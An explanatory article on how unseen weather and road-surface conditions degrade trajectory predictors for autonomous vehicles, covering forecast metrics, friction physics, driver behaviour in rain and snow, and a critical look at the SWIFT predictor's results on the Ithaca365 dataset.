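# Distribution shift in motion predictors for autonomous vehicles under unseen road and weather conditions

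## What does a motion predictor do, and what is distribution shift?

A motion predictor, often called a trajectory predictor, is a model that forecasts where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around an autonomous vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The vehicle needs these forecasts because it takes time to change speed, and if it starts braking only once another car is in the way, it is usually too late. The best current predictors learn from large collections of recorded driving. No collection covers every kind of weather and road condition, so a predictor trained on dry streets may have to forecast traffic on packed snow.

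A condition is the weather and the state of the road surface at a given place and time. An unseen condition is one that does not occur in the predictor's training data. Encountering one is a special case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, state that learned predictors tend to degrade sharply in scenes that their training data represent poorly. However, their tests vary the road layout and surrounding traffic but not the weather, so they do not establish how much an unseen condition degrades a predictor.

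### From sensor data to forecast paths

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common arrangement as a chain. Detection software finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tracking software links the detections over time into a track, or series of past positions, for each road user. The predictor computes future positions from these tracks, usually with a detailed map of lanes and crossings and sometimes with camera images or lidar data. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, then discards options that would lead to a collision. Because each stage uses the previous stage's output, a detection error can cause errors in the track and then in the forecast.

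The chain is a simplification because other drivers react to what the autonomous vehicle does, so its plan changes the future that the predictor forecasts. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that a strict sequence of prediction and then planning makes the vehicle overly cautious. Most public tests of predictors still use that sequence.

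Predictors commonly output several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each, because a single path is rarely enough. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and its track may not show which until it starts to turn. Forecasts typically extend 3 to 6 seconds ahead, according to Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. Researchers train and compare predictors on public datasets with different time spans. In Yao's summary, predictors use 2 seconds of past motion to forecast the next 3 in Argoverse 1, 5 seconds to forecast 6 in Argoverse 2, and 1.1 seconds to forecast 8 in the Waymo Open dataset. A car at 50 km/h covers about 110 metres in 8 seconds, so a small error in predicting its braking can grow into a large error in its predicted position.

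### How far off is a forecast?

In an invented example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) brakes for a stop line on a slippery road. The predictor outputs two paths. Path A, with a probability of 80%, has the car stopping quickly, as it would on dry asphalt. Path B, with a probability of 20%, has it travelling farther. Positions are measured in metres along the lane.

| Seconds ahead | Actual position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
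|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 26 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 31 | 3 |

The displacement error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. (On a real road this is a straight-line distance in two dimensions, but here the car stays on one line, so subtraction is enough.) The average displacement error, ADE, is the mean over the four points, which is 27/4 = 6.75 metres for path A and 6/4 = 1.5 metres for path B. The final displacement error, FDE, uses only the last point and is 13 metres for path A and 3 metres for path B. The most common scores, minADE and minFDE, use only the best path, so this predictor scores 1.5 and 3 metres.

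That score is generous, because the predictor gave the good path a probability of only 20%. A planner that acted mainly on the likelier path would have expected the car to stop 13 metres short of where it ended up. Weighting the two ADEs by their probabilities gives 5.7 metres, and some datasets report such a weighted score next to minADE. The score also depends on how many paths are allowed. According to Yao, researchers usually report minADE for the single most probable path and for the best of six. With one path allowed, the invented predictor scores 6.75 metres instead of 1.5. Yao also describes the miss rate, the share of cases in which no path comes close enough. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 metres, so this case would count as a miss, since even path B ends 3 metres off.

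Papers also take the minimum in different ways. Yao's minADE picks the best path for each road user separately, while the formula in Abdel Madjid and colleagues picks one best set of paths for all road users together, which always gives an equal or larger number. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the metric has the same name. Some of these practices follow from how the models are designed. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) observes that many current predictors either output a fixed set of paths or treat each moment of the future independently, so researchers cannot draw additional complete paths from them.

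### Three ways in which the data can shift

Let $x$ be the observed scene (tracks, map and any images), $w$ the condition and $y$ the future path of a road user. Write $p$ for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in use. Distribution shift means that $p(x,y)$ and $q(x,y)$ differ. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) lists the usual types, including covariate shift, a change in how often each $x$ occurs, and concept shift, a change in which $y$ follows a given $x$. It adds that one unobserved variable can cause several types at once if it affects both $x$ and $y$. The condition $w$ affects both, since snow changes what the sensors record and what drivers do next. Because the types occur together in practice, it is more useful to sort cases by what happens on the road.

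Sometimes the mix of conditions changes while the motion within each condition stays the same. Suppose a predictor learned from recordings of a city where one day in ten was wet, and the vehicle now drives there in a November with six wet days in ten. Cars still brake on wet roads as they did in the recordings. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies the general case, where the shares of different groups change, behaviour within each group stays the same, and there is no record of which group an example belongs to.

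Snow can also change the inputs while other road users move as before. For example, a cyclist may be riding straight ahead along a cleared lane in heavy snowfall. The flakes scatter the laser light, so the tracker loses the cyclist for half a second and then places the rider half a metre to the left, and the predictor forecasts a swerve. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that lidar loses range and accuracy in heavy rain and snow. They also note that predictors learn from clean tracks, whereas the tracks in use are often noisy or incomplete. *SWIFT* (2026), a paper on a predictor of that name, reports that this mismatch can cut accuracy considerably. *Ithaca365* (2022), which presents a dataset of driving in difficult weather, offers some evidence about perception. Its image models located cars and pedestrians more accurately in sun than in snow or at night, but this finding rests on a visual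 comparison of outputs, and the paper did not measure forecasts.

The same past can also lead to a different future. In the invented example, the car approaches its stop line at 40 km/h and the driver brakes. The car stops within about 15 metres on dry asphalt, but on ice it slides over the line because the tyres have little grip. The two tracks can be identical until the driver brakes. Drivers also change their habits in bad weather, which can also change what follows from a given track.

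### One formula, two failures

In the notation above, a forecast is the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a future path given the observed scene. Every scene takes place in some condition, so the probability splits into a sum:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_w p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the correct forecast if condition $w$ is certain, and $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of $w$ given the scene. The overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for each condition, weighted by the probability of that condition. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the same decomposition, with hidden groups in place of conditions.

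Suppose that, of the cars with a certain past track, 2% overrun the stop line on a dry road and 20% on a wet one (all numbers here are invented). In the training data 90% of such scenes were dry, so the forecast probability of an overrun is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a wet November, with 60% of scenes wet, the true probability is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. A predictor without any information about the weather still outputs 3.8%, because it learned that probability from the training mix. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive a correction that multiplies the weight of each group by the ratio of its share in use to its share in training, $q(w)/p(w)$, and then rescales the weights. The ratio is 6 for wet roads and 4/9 for dry roads, which gives a corrected forecast of 12.8% without retraining the predictor.

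The correction requires that every condition met in use also occurs in training, an assumption Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state explicitly. If the training data contains no icy scenes, the correction fails for ice because the ratio has a zero in the denominator. More importantly, there is no learned $p(y \mid x, \text{ice})$ to weight. Even if the driving system correctly infers, with near certainty, that the road is icy, its forecast will still be an extrapolation from how cars move on dry and wet roads.

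The weights can also be wrong, even for conditions that the training data cover well. A driving system can't observe $w$ directly, so it uses an inferred condition, estimated from cameras, other sensors, wheel slip or outside data. Suppose a later version of the predictor has learned from icy roads, where 70% of such cars overrun the line. Black ice covers the road but looks like wet asphalt, so the inferred condition is 95% wet and 5% ice. The forecast probability of an overrun is then 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 70% = 22.5%, less than a third of the true 70%, even though the predictor's forecast for ice alone is accurate.

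A missing $p(y \mid x, w)$ and a wrong $p(w \mid x)$ can look the same to an observer, because in both cases a car does something to which the forecast gave a low probability, but they need different remedies. Data from icy roads, or some physics, would help predict the motion, while better sensing or road reports would help identify the condition. Snow-damaged tracks can contribute to both failures, because the predictor may never have learned how to respond to a jagged track, and the system may infer the condition from the same sensors that the snow has impaired.

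There is some theoretical reason to give the predictor the inferred condition, which makes it a condition-aware predictor. Reddy and colleagues find that variables carrying information about a hidden cause can improve predictions under shift, and an inferred condition is such a variable. However, their examples use tabular data about households, which is very different from traffic data. The benefit also depends on the variable being informative, and an inferred condition of "wet" is not informative when the road is covered in black ice.

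### Uncertainty from missing data

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. A car waiting at a T-junction without indicating may turn left or right, and more training data would not show which. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) call this data uncertainty in *Shifts*. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of training data; their example is a fleet of self-driving cars that begins to operate in a new location. The standard way to estimate knowledge uncertainty is with an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful and can differ where data are missing. If two models each give the car at the T-junction a 50% chance of turning left and a 50% chance of turning right, they agree, and the forecast reflects data uncertainty. If one gives 90% to left and the other 90% to right, the average is still 50–50,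 but their disagreement indicates a lack of training data.

Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single models. Malinin and colleagues argue that this is because each member picks up different accidental patterns from the data, and these partly cancel. But ensembles can fail in unfamiliar weather. The track of a car approaching a junction on ice may look ordinary, and members that all learned from dry roads can agree on a wrong forecast of an ordinary stop.

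### Driving models without a separate predictor

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path for the vehicle. Many of these models still forecast the motion of other road users along the way. UniAD, one of the systems that Abdel Madjid and colleagues review, has modules for tracking, mapping and motion forecasting ahead of its planner. Yao wrote in 2026 that competitive end-to-end systems typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task. The formula and its two failures apply to that task unchanged.

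Other systems drop the explicit prediction step. In the motion-planning task of *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production autonomous vehicles, a model takes camera images, six seconds of the vehicle's own past motion and a coarse route instruction, and directly outputs the vehicle's own path for the next five seconds. The task has no intermediate perception or map modules, and no output in which a tester could check a forecast of the car ahead. *PAVE* still uses ADE and FDE, and *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) uses minADE, but both apply these motion-prediction metrics to the path of the autonomous vehicle itself. A worse score on snow would not count as a measurement of a motion predictor, because the cause could be a worse implicit forecast of other traffic, but it could equally be poorer perception or a human driver in the recordings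 who took a different line.

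## How do weather and road surface change the way other road users move?

Weather and road surface limit how hard a vehicle can brake or turn, and they change what drivers choose to do within that limit. The limit follows from physics once the grip is known, but drivers' choices can only be learned by observing them.

### The limit set by tyre grip

A tyre can push against the road only up to a certain force. Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues (2021), in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control at The Limits of Handling*, write this limit as

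$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z$$

where $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ the sideways force, $F_z$ the load on the tyre and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. Braking and turning draw on the same grip. A tyre that uses 80% of its grip to hold a bend has 60% left for braking, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Suppose a car of mass $m$ brakes in a straight line on a level road with all its tyres at the limit. The total load is $mg$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), so the braking force is $\mu mg$ and the deceleration is $\mu g$. A car that slows from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$ stops after a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which gives

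$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

In a level bend of radius $r$, the tyres must supply a sideways force of $mv^2/r$. Setting this equal to $\mu mg$ gives the highest speed at which the car can hold the bend:

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

The table applies both formulas, using a bend with a radius of 40 metres. The friction values for dry, wet and snowy roads are Svensson and colleagues' examples. For ice, the table uses 0.10, which *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives as the customary figure for a locked, sliding wheel.

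| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Time to stop | Highest speed in the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 12 m | 1.8 s | 64 km/h |
| Wet | 0.5 | 20 m | 2.8 s | 50 km/h |
| Snow | 0.3 | 33 m | 4.7 s | 39 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 14.2 s | 23 km/h |

The distances exclude the driver's reaction time. On ice, the car would still be moving at 22 km/h at the end of an 8-second forecast. The last column is consistent with a demonstration by Svensson and colleagues, in which a vehicle enters a curve at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The vehicle stays in its lane on a dry road but slides into the opposing lane on a wet one.

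Friction limits a vehicle's motion only when the driver needs more grip than the road offers. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.2, so it can look the same on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and snow, but a vehicle cannot brake that hard on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

### How reliable are the friction values?

Published friction coefficients for the same kind of surface differ considerably. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on generating artificial driving video, uses 0.82 for dry roads, 0.34 for flooded ones and 0.24 for snow. *Multipliers for Various Surfaces May Surprise You*, a university lecture slide by Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022), puts the stopping distance on packed snow at 4.5 times that on dry asphalt, which implies a coefficient of about 0.18 if the dry value is 0.8. A car braking from 50 km/h needs 33, 41 or 55 metres to stop, depending on which of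 the three snow values is right. For wet asphalt, a calculation in *Sealing is at the Origin of Rubber Slipping on Wet Roads* gives about 30% less friction than on a dry road at the same rubber temperature, which would lower 0.8 to 0.56, close to the value in the table.

Some of the disagreement comes from the instruments. *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* (2001), a review by the Swedish road research institute VTI, found that countries use their own devices and methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. Aurora's *Roadway Friction Modeling* (2023), a study for a group of highway agencies, reports that sensors agree closely on roads with good grip but can diverge below a friction coefficient of about 0.6, where accurate values matter most.

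A single friction coefficient is also a simplification. National Academies Press' *Primer on Friction* explains that the textbook model, which assumes a constant coefficient, does not hold for air-filled tyres because their grip varies with speed and with how much the wheel slips. A bald tyre on a smooth wet road, for example, loses a lot of grip as speed rises. The coefficient describes a tyre and a road together, so a car with worn tyres may slide where the autonomous vehicle would not. The formulas are accurate enough to estimate how large the effect of a surface is, but not to predict exactly where a particular car will stop.

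### How drivers respond to rain and snow

According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, average speeds on main roads with traffic signals fall by 10 to 25% on wet pavement and by 30 to 40% on snow or slush. Average freeway speeds fall by 3 to 13% in light rain or snow, 3 to 16% in heavy rain and 5 to 40% in heavy snow. Drivers can also take 5 to 50% longer to get moving at a signal, which affects any prediction of their motion in the first seconds after a green light.

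Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so to keep it constant, drivers must reduce speed in proportion to the square root of the friction coefficient. For the values in the table, that means driving 21% slower on a wet road, 39% slower on snow and 65% slower on ice. The range of reductions on signalled roads includes the wet-road and snow figures. On freeways in heavy rain, however, drivers slow by only 3 to 16%, so they need 13 to 51% more braking distance than on a dry road. This comparison is rough because it combines average speeds with typical friction values. But VTI reports that several studies of bare roads, dry or wet, found a dramatic rise in crash risk once friction fell below certain thresholds, which suggests that drivers do not fully compensate for lost grip. For winter roads, VTI considers the available estimates few and unreliable.

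Drivers also change how closely they follow. *Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior* (Hjelkrem, 2016) combined data from a weather station and a roadside sensor that weighs passing vehicles, giving about 70,000 joint observations in Norway. On snow-covered roads, both cars and heavy vehicles drove more slowly and left longer time gaps. Precipitation had a large effect on how cars followed but no apparent effect on heavy vehicles, so a single weather correction for all traffic would be wrong for trucks in the rain. In a separate analysis of about 670,000 time gaps, the gap depended on the type of the following vehicle, not the type of the leader.

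Averages like these do not show what each driver does. If mean speed falls by 10%, every driver may have slowed by 10%, or half of them may have slowed by 20%. Naturalistic studies, which record ordinary drivers in instrumented cars, can separate the two cases. One such study, cited in *SceneFactory* (2026), used data from the US research programme SHRP2 and found that rain raised the probability of a speed reduction by 23 to 29%, though this does not show how much drivers slowed. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used the same programme to study lane keeping, lane changes, speed choice and the gaps that drivers accept in traffic. They note that earlier research mostly relied on aggregate data, which may not represent driving at the level of individual trajectories, the level at which motion predictors forecast.

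It is also unclear whether bad weather makes people drive more alike. FHWA reports that the variance of speeds can fall by 25% during rain. Researchers at UGPTI, a transport institute in North Dakota, suggest that winter weather may increase it, because each driver judges the severity differently. Both could be true, since rain and snow differ, but the UGPTI suggestion is only a hypothesis.

### Falling rain and slippery roads are separate causes

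Rain, snow and fog in the air reduce visibility, while water, snow and ice on the road reduce grip. Poor visibility and poor grip often occur together, but ice can form on a clear night, a road can stay wet for hours after the rain stops, and fog can lie over dry asphalt. *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2020) likewise distinguishes conditions on the road surface from conditions in the air above it.

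Crash statistics reflect the difference between weather and road surface. *Rain and Flooding*, an archived web page with older US figures, reports that 75% of weather-related crashes happened on wet pavement and 47% during rainfall. At least 28% therefore happened on wet pavement when no rain was falling. FHWA's more recent count, about 745,000 crashes a year for 2019 to 2023, includes only crashes in adverse atmospheric conditions, so it excludes crashes on ice under a clear sky.

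Drivers may respond more to reduced visibility than to reduced grip. FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* cites a 1990 study in which wet pavement did not affect speeds until visibility fell. This conflicts with the 10 to 25% reduction on wet signalled roads. Rain may have been falling on many of the wet roads in the underlying studies, which could explain the difference, and the road types also differ. The driving-simulator evidence is mixed. Wirthmüller and colleagues summarise two studies in which drivers kept longer distances in fog, but only one found a clear drop in speed in fog. The other found lower speeds on wet or icy roads.

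VTI lists the cues that lead drivers to adapt, including the look of the road, the weather, the sound of the tyres and whether the vehicle is sliding. Black ice under a clear sky provides almost none of these cues until the car begins to slide, so a driver may reach it at normal speed. A predictor should therefore treat rain and slipperiness as separate inputs, because rain mostly affects what drivers choose to do, while slipperiness determines whether the car can do it.

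### Standing water, snowbanks and loose surfaces

Deep water can lift a car's tyres off the road, and a car that aquaplanes like this barely responds to steering or braking. The *Primer on Friction* states that above 90 km/h the coarse texture of a wet road accounts for over 90% of its friction, so a wet road that traffic has worn smooth is especially slippery at high speed, even before a car aquaplanes. Water also collects in wheel ruts, and some drivers will move sideways to avoid it. If a car brakes hard with its left wheels in water and its right wheels on drained asphalt, it turns to the right because that side has more grip.

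Snow and flooding can also obstruct lanes, according to FHWA, and so change where cars can drive. After ploughing, a snowbank may cover the outer metre of a lane, so cars drive closer to the centre line or across it. The predictor's map still shows the lane at its full width, so a forecast that follows the mapped centre will put the car in the wrong lateral position even if it predicts the speed correctly.

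The lecture slide by Lumetta and Roy Choudhury lists stopping distances as 1.32 times as long on dry earth as on dry asphalt, 1.5 times as long on gravel or sand, and 1.64 times as long on wet earth. A car that needs 12 metres to stop on dry asphalt would need roughly 16 to 20 metres on these unpaved surfaces. These figures are only a rough guide because the slide uses a deliberately simple model for teaching.

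*Rubber Friction* (2025) argues that sand, which road crews spread on ice to improve grip, can make a road more slippery than clean ice below −5°C. The sand removes the adhesion between rubber and ice, and the grip from grains ploughing through the ice may not make up for it. Some experiments support this claim. So a record that a road has been sanded is weak evidence that cars on it can stop.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

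The measurements above cover only motor traffic, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for pedestrians or cyclists. A cyclist has to lean to turn. In a steady turn of radius $r$ at speed $v$, the tangent of the lean angle equals $v^2/(gr)$, which cannot exceed the friction coefficient. This limits the lean to about 39 degrees on dry asphalt and 6 degrees on ice, so the tightest turn at 20 km/h has a radius of about 4 metres on dry asphalt and 31 metres on ice. A cyclist on ice can therefore hardly swerve, and one who tries is likely to fall, a kind of motion that cars do not have.

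Snow can also change where people ride and walk. A cyclist may ride in the traffic lane because the cycle lane is full of ploughed snow, and a pedestrian may walk in the road because nobody has cleared the pavement. Both may be moving normally, but in parts of the street where the training data contain few similar tracks.

### Caution and loss of grip cause opposite errors

A car's track already contains its current speed, so slower traffic does not necessarily make a forecast worse. The error comes from how the car moves next. In an invented example, 100 cars drive one after another along a snowy street at 9 m/s (32 km/h), and each meets a stationary queue 40 metres ahead. A predictor trained on dry roads forecasts that each driver will hold that speed for two seconds and then brake at 3 m/s², which puts the car 30 metres further along the road after four seconds.

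Of the 100 drivers, 99 are cautious and brake gently at once, at 1.35 m/s². After four seconds they have covered 25.2 metres, so the forecast is 4.8 metres too long. The remaining driver brakes at the predicted time, but on a patch of ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. After the same four seconds, that car has covered 34 metres and is still moving at 7 m/s. The forecast is 4 metres too short, and the car will hit the queue.

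Suppose an engineer notices that the forecast distances are too long on average and shortens them all by 4.7 metres. The average error falls from 4.8 to about 0.2 metres, but the error for the sliding car more than doubles, to 8.7 metres. Adjusting a dry-road predictor to match average winter driving can therefore make it less accurate in the rare dangerous case.

A predictor that outputs several paths could include both the early stop and the slide, but it would need examples of slides to learn from. Ordinary winter recordings contain few of them, and some datasets contain no bad weather. One example is highD, which covers about 45,000 km of driving on German highways. Wirthmüller and colleagues point out that its makers filmed from drones, which need good visibility and suitable flying weather.

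## How do predictors use weather and road-surface information?

Most motion predictors receive no explicit information about the weather or the road surface. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides predictors into those that work from tracks and maps and those that work directly from sensor data. A predictor that has only tracks and a map can detect snow indirectly, from how traffic is moving. Camera images can show the snow itself, but a predictor that receives them may never learn to use that information, especially if few of its training images contain snow.

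In 2020, Wirthmüller and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on context had dealt almost entirely with the traffic situation, such as lane markings and nearby vehicles. They distinguish this from external conditions, such as weather, time of day, traffic density and country, which are the same for every vehicle in the scene and barely change during a forecast. Their experiments used traffic density because the highD recordings contain no bad weather. In denser traffic, the error in predicted lateral position fell for cars that kept their lane, but rose or stayed about the same for cars that were changing lanes. The effect of weather could plausibly depend on the manoeuvre too.

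The gap is partly due to a shortage of data. According to *Ithaca365*, as of 2022 none of the large nuScenes, Argoverse, Waymo and Lyft datasets contained snow, although some had rain and night driving. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset contains snow, but it has only about 7,000 labelled frames and few scenes without snow for comparison. A developer can add a "snow" input to a predictor trained on nuScenes, but the predictor will have no examples from which to learn how snow affects traffic.

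### What form can the information take?

The simplest input is a label such as "snowy", which the system infers from its cameras or takes from a weather report, but this label doesn't distinguish a ploughed street from an unploughed one. A friction value is more specific, since friction limits how hard a car can brake or turn, but it contains no information about visibility. Some designs give the predictor features from the camera images without naming the weather, and others alter the map to show that snow has covered the lane lines.

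A designer can add a label to the inputs of a single model, or use it to choose between several expert models, each trained on one part of the data. Wirthmüller and colleagues cite a study of road intersections in which dividing the cases among experts worked better than adding inputs. For weather, though, a snow expert would be trained only on the snowy recordings, and there would be no expert for conditions missing from the training data.

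### SWIFT, step by step

*SWIFT* (Strategic Weather-informed Image-based Forecasting for Trajectories), by Xia, Nino and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University, presents a condition-aware predictor that infers a weather label from camera images. It extends an earlier predictor, Trajectron++, and needs no detailed map. A separate 2026 predictor is also called SWIFT.

SWIFT represents the scene as a network of vehicles and pedestrians, with a link between two road users who are close enough for one to affect the other. Four encoders then convert the recent past into features, which are lists of numbers that later stages can use:

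1. The track encoder processes the past positions of each road user.
2. The interaction encoder processes the links between road users. It uses the same learned weights for all pairs of one type, such as vehicle and vehicle.
3. The image encoder processes the recent camera images.
4. The edge encoder processes the same images after a standard algorithm has reduced them to outlines, which show the shapes of lanes, roads and vehicles.

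A classifier attached to the image encoder assigns a probability to each of four labels: sunny, rainy, snowy and night. It picks the right label for 91 to 98% of test images, depending on the condition. The labels describe how a scene looks, so a road with black ice on a clear morning would count as sunny. A snowy night has to be labeled either snowy or night, because the data contained too few mixed scenes to train a separate class.

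The label $w$ then affects the forecast in two places. SWIFT sorts possible behaviour into 25 intents, which the network learns from the data and which roughly correspond to choices such as turning left or going straight. With $x$ and $y$ as before and $z$ for the intent, the forecast is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z, w)\, p(z \mid x, w)$$

The first factor lets the weather change the path a road user follows for a given intent, and the second lets it change how likely each intent is. In snow, for example, drivers may take longer to overtake and do so less often. The sum is over intents but not over weather, so if the network passes on only the most probable weather label, a scene that is 60% likely to be rainy and 40% likely to be snowy gets the same forecast as one that is certainly rainy.

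The decoder takes the features, the intent and the label, and outputs controls for each future time step. A simple model of motion converts these controls into positions. For vehicles, SWIFT uses a unicycle model, which in its standard form is

$$\dot{p}_x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot{p}_y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot{\theta} = \omega, \quad \dot{v} = a$$

where $p_x$ and $p_y$ give the position, $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ the speed, $\omega$ the rate of turning and $a$ the acceleration. (For pedestrians it uses a simpler model that adds up velocity over time.) *SWIFT* describes the resulting paths as feasible, but only in the sense that a car cannot jump sideways. The equations contain no friction. If the decoder outputs braking at 5 m/s² for a car at 50 km/h on ice, the forecast will have the car stop in 19 metres, when it really needs about 98. Nor can a unicycle model represent a skid, in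 which a car points one way and moves another.

The whole network is trained jointly, using the true weather labels and the actual paths. The loss penalises wrong weather labels, displacement error, and predicted paths that imply a different intent from the real one.

### The Ithaca365 experiment

Xia and colleagues tested SWIFT mainly on *Ithaca365*, a dataset recorded by a research car that drove the same 15 km loop 40 times over a year and a half. The loop includes a university campus, a town centre, a highway and rural roads, and the car drove it both before and after snowploughs had passed. Because the route stays the same, road layout cannot explain a difference between sunny and snowy scores.

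Of the 40 drives, 15 were sunny, 9 snowy, 8 rainy and 8 at night. *SWIFT* uses 8 drives from each condition to balance them, with 75% of every drive for training and 25% for testing. It describes object annotations at a rate of ten per second, whereas the first release of the dataset had three-dimensional boxes for only 175 lidar scans. If software produced the later annotations, snow could have distorted the recorded paths used as ground truth, and some of the apparent prediction error in snow would be measurement error.

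The table gives the ADE, in metres over 4 seconds, of the most probable path in SWIFT's evaluation. The last column gives the increase in ADE from sunny to snowy scenes.

| Predictor | Sunny | Night | Rainy | Snowy | All test data | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 0.666 | 0.722 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 15% |
| AgentFormer | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.939 | 12% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.889 | 0.935 | 1.002 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 12% |
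| FQA | 0.871 | 0.982 | 1.164 | 1.131 | 1.001 | 30% |

SWIFT had the lowest error of the four predictors compared here in every condition, and its overall error was 22% lower than Trajectron++'s. This comparison leaves out a fifth predictor, S-LSTM, because its printed error in sunny weather, 0.725 metres over 4 seconds, is lower than its error over 3 seconds and is almost certainly a misprint.

### Did the weather label cause the improvement?

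Xia and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of SWIFT matter. They started from Trajectron++ without a map and added one component at a time. The errors are again in metres over 4 seconds.

| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks and interactions only | 0.956 | 2.957 |
| With camera images | 0.925 | 2.657 |
| With the weather classifier | 0.771 | 2.392 |
| With image outlines | 0.759 | 2.281 |
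| With the displacement penalty | 0.753 | 2.250 |
| With the intent penalty (full SWIFT) | 0.741 | 2.171 |

The classifier accounts for 0.154 metres of the 0.215-metre total reduction in ADE, or about 72%. The reduction in FDE is split more evenly, with 0.300 metres from the images and 0.265 metres from the classifier.

This is the best evidence in *SWIFT* that an inferred condition helps a predictor, but the benefit could have another cause. Adding the classifier also trains the image encoder to detect snow, rain and darkness, which could make its features more useful even if the decoder did not use the label. Keeping the same classifier but giving the decoder a random label would separate the two effects, but the study does not include this test.

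The scores by condition also don't show that a weather label is especially helpful in bad weather. SWIFT's error is 0.223 metres lower than Trajectron++'s in sun and 0.228 metres lower in snow. A label can help in sunny scenes too, since it stops the predictor from mixing in snowy driving. But much of SWIFT's advantage must come from something other than recognising snow, because it also did well on nuScenes, which has no snow. Its 4-second ADE there was 0.50 metres, against 0.82 for Trajectron++ with a map. Over 6 seconds, the map-based predictor PGP was slightly better, at 1.32 metres against SWIFT's 1.35.

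### Is SWIFT more robust in bad weather?

*SWIFT* claims that its accuracy varies less with the weather than that of the other predictors, based on how much each predictor's error rises in rain and snow. Its average ADE in those conditions is about 3% higher than its ADE on all test data, compared with about 4% higher for Trajectron++ and 5% for AgentFormer.

The all-weather figure already includes the rainy and snowy scenes, so the comparison understates the rise in error. From sunny to snowy scenes, SWIFT's ADE rises by 15%, compared with 12% for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. The increase is about 0.10 m for all three models. SWIFT's percentage is higher because it starts from a smaller error, so snow seems to affect the three about equally.

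Even the 3% depends on how the overall average is calculated. The unweighted mean of SWIFT's scores in the four conditions is 0.728 metres, lower than the 0.741 reported for all test data, while AgentFormer's is slightly higher than its reported figure. No set of weights for the four conditions reproduces both overall figures, which is odd if both predictors were tested on the same scenes. Measured against the unweighted means, the rise in rain and snow is 4.7% for SWIFT and 4.5% for the other two, so SWIFT no longer has the claimed advantage.

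The published absolute errors may also understate snow's effect on predictions in general because they do not adjust for speed. Slower cars travel shorter distances, so forecast errors tend to be smaller. If traffic on the snowy drives was 30% slower, which is plausible given the FHWA speed data, SWIFT's error per metre travelled rose by about 64%, compared with 15% in absolute terms.

None of this tests an unseen condition, because all four conditions were in the training data. Each test stretch also came from a drive whose other 75% was used for training, so the snowy test scenes showed the same snowfalls the predictor had learned from, a few kilometres further along the road.

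### Friction as an input

Researchers already use friction estimates in motion planners. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (2021) describes a planner that uses an estimate of the friction on the road ahead to limit the tyre forces at each step of the vehicle's own planned path. A patch of ice 30 metres away therefore restricts only the part of the plan in which the vehicle is on the ice.

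A designer could apply the same idea to other cars by restricting the controls in a decoder like SWIFT's. In a unicycle model the sideways acceleration is $v\omega$, so on a level road the grip limit becomes

$$\sqrt{a^2 + (v\omega)^2} \le \mu g$$

A car going round a bend of 40 metres radius at 10 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s². On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car can still brake at up to 7.4 m/s². On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it can brake at only 1.6 m/s², so the predictor would rule out a forecast in which the car stops hard in the bend.

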